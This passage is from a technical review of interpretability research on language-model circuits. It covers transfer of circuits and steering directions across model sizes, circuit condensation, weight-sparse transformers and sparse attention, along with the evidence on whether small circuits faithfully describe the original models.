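Transfer can be poor even when the larger model has the mechanism, as in GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues found largely the same IOI mechanism in GPT-2 small and medium, and direct attribution scores 1.42 on IOI in GPT-2 medium. DFA scores 0.25 when trained on the other tasks, which is unsurprising because GPT-2 small gets at most 10% of answers right on any of them, leaving little for $W$ to learn. But DFA also scores only 0.22 when trained on IOI itself. There must be a matrix that ranks the components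 as direct attribution does, so the training failed to find a good solution. One possible cause is that training allows partial masks such as 0.5, while the test keeps or ablates whole components.

### When the method saves computation

Training $W$ requires many runs of the large model, so DFA saves compute only when $W$ is reused across tasks. For each new task, the researcher computes scores in the small model, multiplies them by $W$, and runs the large model only to check the predicted circuit.

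How much computation DFA saves also depends on the method it is compared with. Training $W$ on five tasks uses between 30,880 and 65,170 prompts. If direct attribution needs 1,000 prompts per task and five backward passes per prompt, it takes 5,000 backward passes per task, so training $W$ once through 60,000 prompts takes as many as direct attribution on 12 tasks. Compared with methods that patch every component or edge separately, DFA would start saving computation after far fewer tasks. Neither comparison matters much for Qwen2.5, where the predicted circuits are too poor to use.

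### Mapping directions instead of components

Other researchers have had more success transferring directions in the residual stream. They typically run the same text through both models and fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. They then apply the map to a steering vector from the small model and add the result to the large model's residual stream.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* reports that a direction from Gemma 2 2B that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests worked about as well in the 9B model as the 9B model's own direction, in a test with 15 responses at each steering strength. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred steering vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B to 8B, usually with similar effects. These are the pairs of sizes for which DFA did much worse than direct attribution.

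Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested the largest gap in model size, using a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B double-check its reasoning less often. When mapped to models with up to 235 billion parameters, the direction shortened their answers to maths problems by 30% to 35%. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers slightly longer. Vitenko had to tune the steering strength separately for each model, and accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in the larger models.

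Transfer can be uneven within one pair of models. In work on model stitching, Chen and colleagues took directions that change the language of a response and mapped them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The mapped directions worked well for some languages and badly for others, and they worked better for more common languages. Features that track sentence structure also transferred more consistently than features that track meaning.

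Successfully mapping a direction to a larger model does not show that the circuit carries over. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads write a signal about which name to avoid, and the name-movers read it. If steering a larger model with the mapped signal changes its answer, some later components respond to that direction. But steering bypasses the components that would have produced the signal, so it cannot test that part of the circuit. The larger model might compute the signal with different heads or with MLP blocks, or might not use it in normal operation.

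The components that read a direction can also differ between models. Chen and colleagues mapped a feature from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium. In the small model, the feature increases a later head's attention to the start-of-text marker, which effectively switches the head off. In the medium model, it had the same effect on one head but reduced attention to the marker elsewhere.

A good map doesn't even guarantee that two networks represent the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected image classifiers to networks trained on different tasks and types of data, and even to clustered random noise, and the combinations still worked. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this to the standard test not checking which input changes each network ignores. The problem is probably less severe for Chen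 and colleagues' maps, since they are trained to match the other model's vectors rather than to get the right answer.

Researchers could use a mapped direction to search for a circuit. For IOI, they could map the S-inhibition signal from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, predict that the heads whose outputs vary most along the mapped direction are the S-inhibition heads, and ablate those heads to check. Merullo and colleagues have identified these heads in GPT-2 medium, so researchers could also compare the prediction with known results.

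## Training a model to have smaller circuits

The methods described so far do not change the model's weights. Researchers can also train a model until it uses fewer parts for a task, which makes the circuit easier to check. However, the smaller circuit belongs to the retrained model, and the training might have created a new mechanism that reveals little about the original.

### Condensing a task into fewer edges

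Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, shrinks the circuit for one chosen task by repeating four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%, so that they carry values from the corrupted prompt.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted circuit.
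4. Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of its starting level and the adapted model predicts other text almost as well as before (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, may rise by 5%). Otherwise, undo the cut and the training, and try a cut half the size.

The graph has 2,041 edges. It is coarser than the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small because all the heads in a layer share one input. Ten successful cuts, each removing 30% of the remaining edges, would leave 58, the size of the condensed IOI circuit.

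If the adapter learned from the correct answers in step 3, it could relearn the task through the remaining edges. The original model's full set of probabilities is a stricter target, but as Senthil Kumar acknowledges, it constrains only the outputs.

The experiments covered IOI, subject–verb agreement, induction and docstring completion in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, with three runs for each combination of task and model. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at comparable accuracy. The number of edges fell by an average factor of 8.1, with factors of about 18 for IOI and induction, 5.1 for agreement and 2.7 for docstrings.

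Nearly all of this gain came from changing the weights. When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 settings, by an average of 7.4 times. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by an EAP-IG search, roughly halved the size of the original circuits but left them 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

Training can sometimes produce smaller circuits than condensation does. Another control trained the adapter and a mask over the edges together, without the step-by-step cuts. This method produced no acceptable circuit in 20 settings, but its circuits were smaller than the condensed ones in five others. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuit had only five edges.

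### Testing every subset

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had 13 edges or fewer, few enough to test every subset. Eleven of them contained no smaller faithful circuit. Senthil Kumar calls these exactly minimal. In the terms used earlier they are subset-minimal, because a smaller faithful circuit could use edges that the tests did not include. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and the last had 12 edges, of which three were enough for a faithful circuit.

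Seventeen of the 19 circuits come from the two Gemma 3 models and the other two from Llama 3.2 3B, so these tests provide little evidence about the other models. Most of the larger condensed circuits probably contain unnecessary edges. In a typical circuit for each task, only 2.5% to 15% of the edges lowered accuracy by at least 5 points when removed alone, whereas every edge did in circuits of up to eight edges.

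### Condensed circuits in smaller and larger models

The table gives the median number of edges across three runs.

| Model | Edges in the graph | IOI | Agreement | Induction | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,993 | 18 | 263 | 104 | 519 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20,329 | 10 | 314 | 91 | 697 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3,537 | 12 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
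| Gemma 3 4B | 10,745 | 4 | 180 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,054 | 404 | 1,877 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13,833 | 94 | 205 | 228 | 475 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

Within each model family, circuit size does not follow a single trend as models get larger. The larger Llama model has smaller circuits for IOI and induction but larger ones for agreement and docstrings. In Gemma, only the IOI circuit shrinks as model size increases. In Qwen3, the circuits for agreement and induction shrink with each increase in model size, while those for IOI and docstrings are smallest in the 1.7B model. Senthil Kumar does not infer a scaling law from eight models.

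The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, because their graphs are the same size. The larger model has the smaller circuit on all four tasks, and the ranges across runs do not overlap. But on docstrings, the loop often stopped because it reached the perplexity limit while accuracy was still perfect. The smaller model's circuit may be larger there because its adapter did more harm to the model's predictions on other text, not because the task needs more edges.

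Other differences in the table are within the variation between runs. The IOI circuit in Llama 3.2 3B ranged from 8 to 267 edges across runs.

### Whether the condensed circuit describes the original model

Senthil Kumar offers evidence that the condensed circuits reflect how the original model works. The circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. Their edges also mattered before the training. The circuit that EAP-IG found in the unmodified model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, but 8% of a random set of edges of the same size. This overlap is partly a result of the method, because condensation begins by discarding the edges that EAP-IG ranks lowest in the original model.

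Training the adapter around random edges gives a better argument. If an adapter could build a new mechanism anywhere, a random set of edges the same size as the condensed circuit should also work. The random sets did not match the condensed circuit in any of the 32 settings, even with four times as much training as one round of the loop allows. As with earlier comparisons with random edges, this evidence is weak when the circuits are very small, but the random sets also failed when they had hundreds of edges.

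Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to 26 heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, so the condensed circuit can be compared with a known mechanism. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. A circuit of equal accuracy from the unmodified model had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit kept all three name-movers but lost the previous-token heads and three of the eight backup name-movers. Senthil Kumar therefore describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

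The interchange interventions on this task are harder to interpret. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name-movers and checked whether the answer changed as the published algorithm predicts. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of prompt pairs for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the circuit from the unmodified model and 64.5% for the whole unmodified model, GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 small does, whereas a circuit that accurately described GPT-2 small's response to this swap would score about 64.5%. Some of the difference may arise because ablation removes other routes to the answer, and smaller circuits keep fewer of them.

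Another test measured how well the circuits could predict the original model's mistakes. It covered 11 settings, all for agreement or induction. Given one prompt that the original model got wrong and one that it got right, the condensed circuit had the lower margin on the wrong one 89% of the time in the median setting, compared with 65% for a circuit of the same size from the unmodified model. However, larger faithful circuits from the unmodified model reached 98%, so condensation helps here only if the circuit has to be small.

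The adapted models also differ from the originals outside the task. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, although the increase on the loop's own test text stayed within its 5% limit. Overall, condensed circuits seem to be built from parts that the original model relied on, but the evidence does not establish that the original model combines those parts in the same way or needs so few of them.

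### Models with most weights held at zero

Condensation reduces the circuit for one task in an existing model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models in which every task has few connections to use (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

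Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To measure circuit size, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's smallest units, including single neurons and single channels of attention heads, and replaced the value of every unit outside the mask with that unit's average. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They counted each nonzero weight between two units as an edge, so their edge counts are not comparable with those for Circuit Condensation.

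Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
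3. The sign of the copied signal decides which closing mark the model predicts.

Researchers can also use a circuit this simple to predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models also use some kind of average, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

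*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. It reports separate explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

### Capability and circuit size

For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues made the model wider, increasing the total number of weights but keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, predictions improved and circuits shrank. In a wider model, there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them.

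This differs from growth in Pythia or Qwen, where almost every added weight is nonzero, so it gives no reason to expect smaller circuits in larger dense models. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

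### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Since the largest models will remain dense, sparse circuits are mainly useful if dense models work in a similar way. To study this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention or MLP block, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's residual stream vector $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's terms, and a decoder $g_i$ translates the sparse vector $h_i^s$ back. Besides the usual prediction loss and a term that compares the translated vectors directly, the training minimises

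$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^d \,\|\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big) + \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^d \,\|\, T_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

where $y^d$ is the dense model's prediction, and $S_i$ and $T_i$ run the rest of the sparse and dense models from block $i$ onwards. The loss is small when a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with the same result. This is stricter than matching final outputs, because the two models have to be interchangeable at every block.

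Gao and colleagues then used a bridge to edit a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, to a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the predicted direction.

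Like the steering vectors in the previous section, these edits cannot test how the dense model normally computes the signal. The researchers also ran only two tests, on channels they had picked by hand, and they describe the work as preliminary.

### Small circuits that misdescribe their own model

A sparse circuit can also fail to describe the sparse model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third, but the circuits often worked differently from the models.

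In one test, Drori made up a nonsense task in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten units for the real task of choosing "she" or "he". The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the larger circuit from parts with other uses.

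The circuits for real tasks had similar problems. When choosing a pronoun, one head in the original sparse model attended strongly to the person's name, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token and relied on channels that were active only on names. Some units also changed their role once the search had removed the others. For example, one unit classified sentences as questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

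The clearest failure came from a simplified version of IOI, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but in every training sentence the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first rule. But many of the circuits found in 77 successful searches, which differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, used only the second rule.

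Drori blames the search, not sparse training. One cause may be the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream. Removing most units weakens the stream, so this step amplifies what remains, and a few units can have an outsized effect. Fixing the scale at its original value produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another.

Drori's results do not apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori set units outside the circuit to zero instead of to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more units. Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits ruined performance, but acknowledge that the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. A commenter on Drori's post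 suggests a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which units outside the circuit to ablate.

### Sparser attention and sparser matrices

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoid training a new model from scratch. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens in an attention head:

$$\big[A \odot \text{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\big)\big]V$$

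Each entry of $A$ is 0 or 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so a 0 blocks the connection. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's prediction loss stays below a limit. It also penalises differences from the original model's predictions.

Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B to use fewer attention connections. GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with only slightly higher loss. They then counted the attention heads and connections each model needed to preserve 90% of its logit difference on indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and docstring tasks. The original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections. On one copying prompt, the sparse GPT-2 small needed nine heads, while the original needed 61.

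The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in connections. The sparse models have over 200 times fewer active connections in total, so a large drop within each circuit is almost inevitable, but they have as many heads as before. The evidence that the models still work in the same way comes mainly from their outputs, including similar benchmark scores, so the nine heads could be the most important of the original 61 or heads that took on the task during training. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

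Approximating the original weights directly leaves less room for a new mechanism. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses these units so that $AB$ gives nearly the same output as $W$ on typical text. The replacement therefore has to match the original at each matrix, not just in the model's final predictions.

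Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. At the same level of prediction loss, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from trained alternatives. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the small errors added up, so Yan and colleagues had to fine-tune the new weights on next-token prediction, which relaxes the constraint on each matrix. They also measured the circuits against the replacement model, so even a perfect circuit would differ from the original model wherever the replacement does.

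### A sparse model as a reference

In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina released a sparse model for testing interpretability methods, described in *Sparse Transformer*. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Its weights are dense, but only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can contribute at a time.

Its neurons are easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron in a sample and used it to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the dense model. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached this level, and the median size was 12. Each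 of these circuits covers a single prompt and leaves all the attention heads running, so they are not comparable with the others in this section.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 versions with different widths and numbers of active neurons. They estimate that a model with eight active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. This is a much smaller penalty than for sparse weights, but the models were tiny.

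Because the MLP neurons are known, researchers can check whether a method recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct one block's outputs, and a similar network, called a transcoder, to predict those outputs from the block's inputs. The transcoder's features matched the real neurons' output directions more closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder.

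They also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Researchers could test a method such as sparse factorisation by applying it to the dense MLP and checking whether it recovers the sparse neurons. The test would also need to include a comparison of the two networks under interventions.
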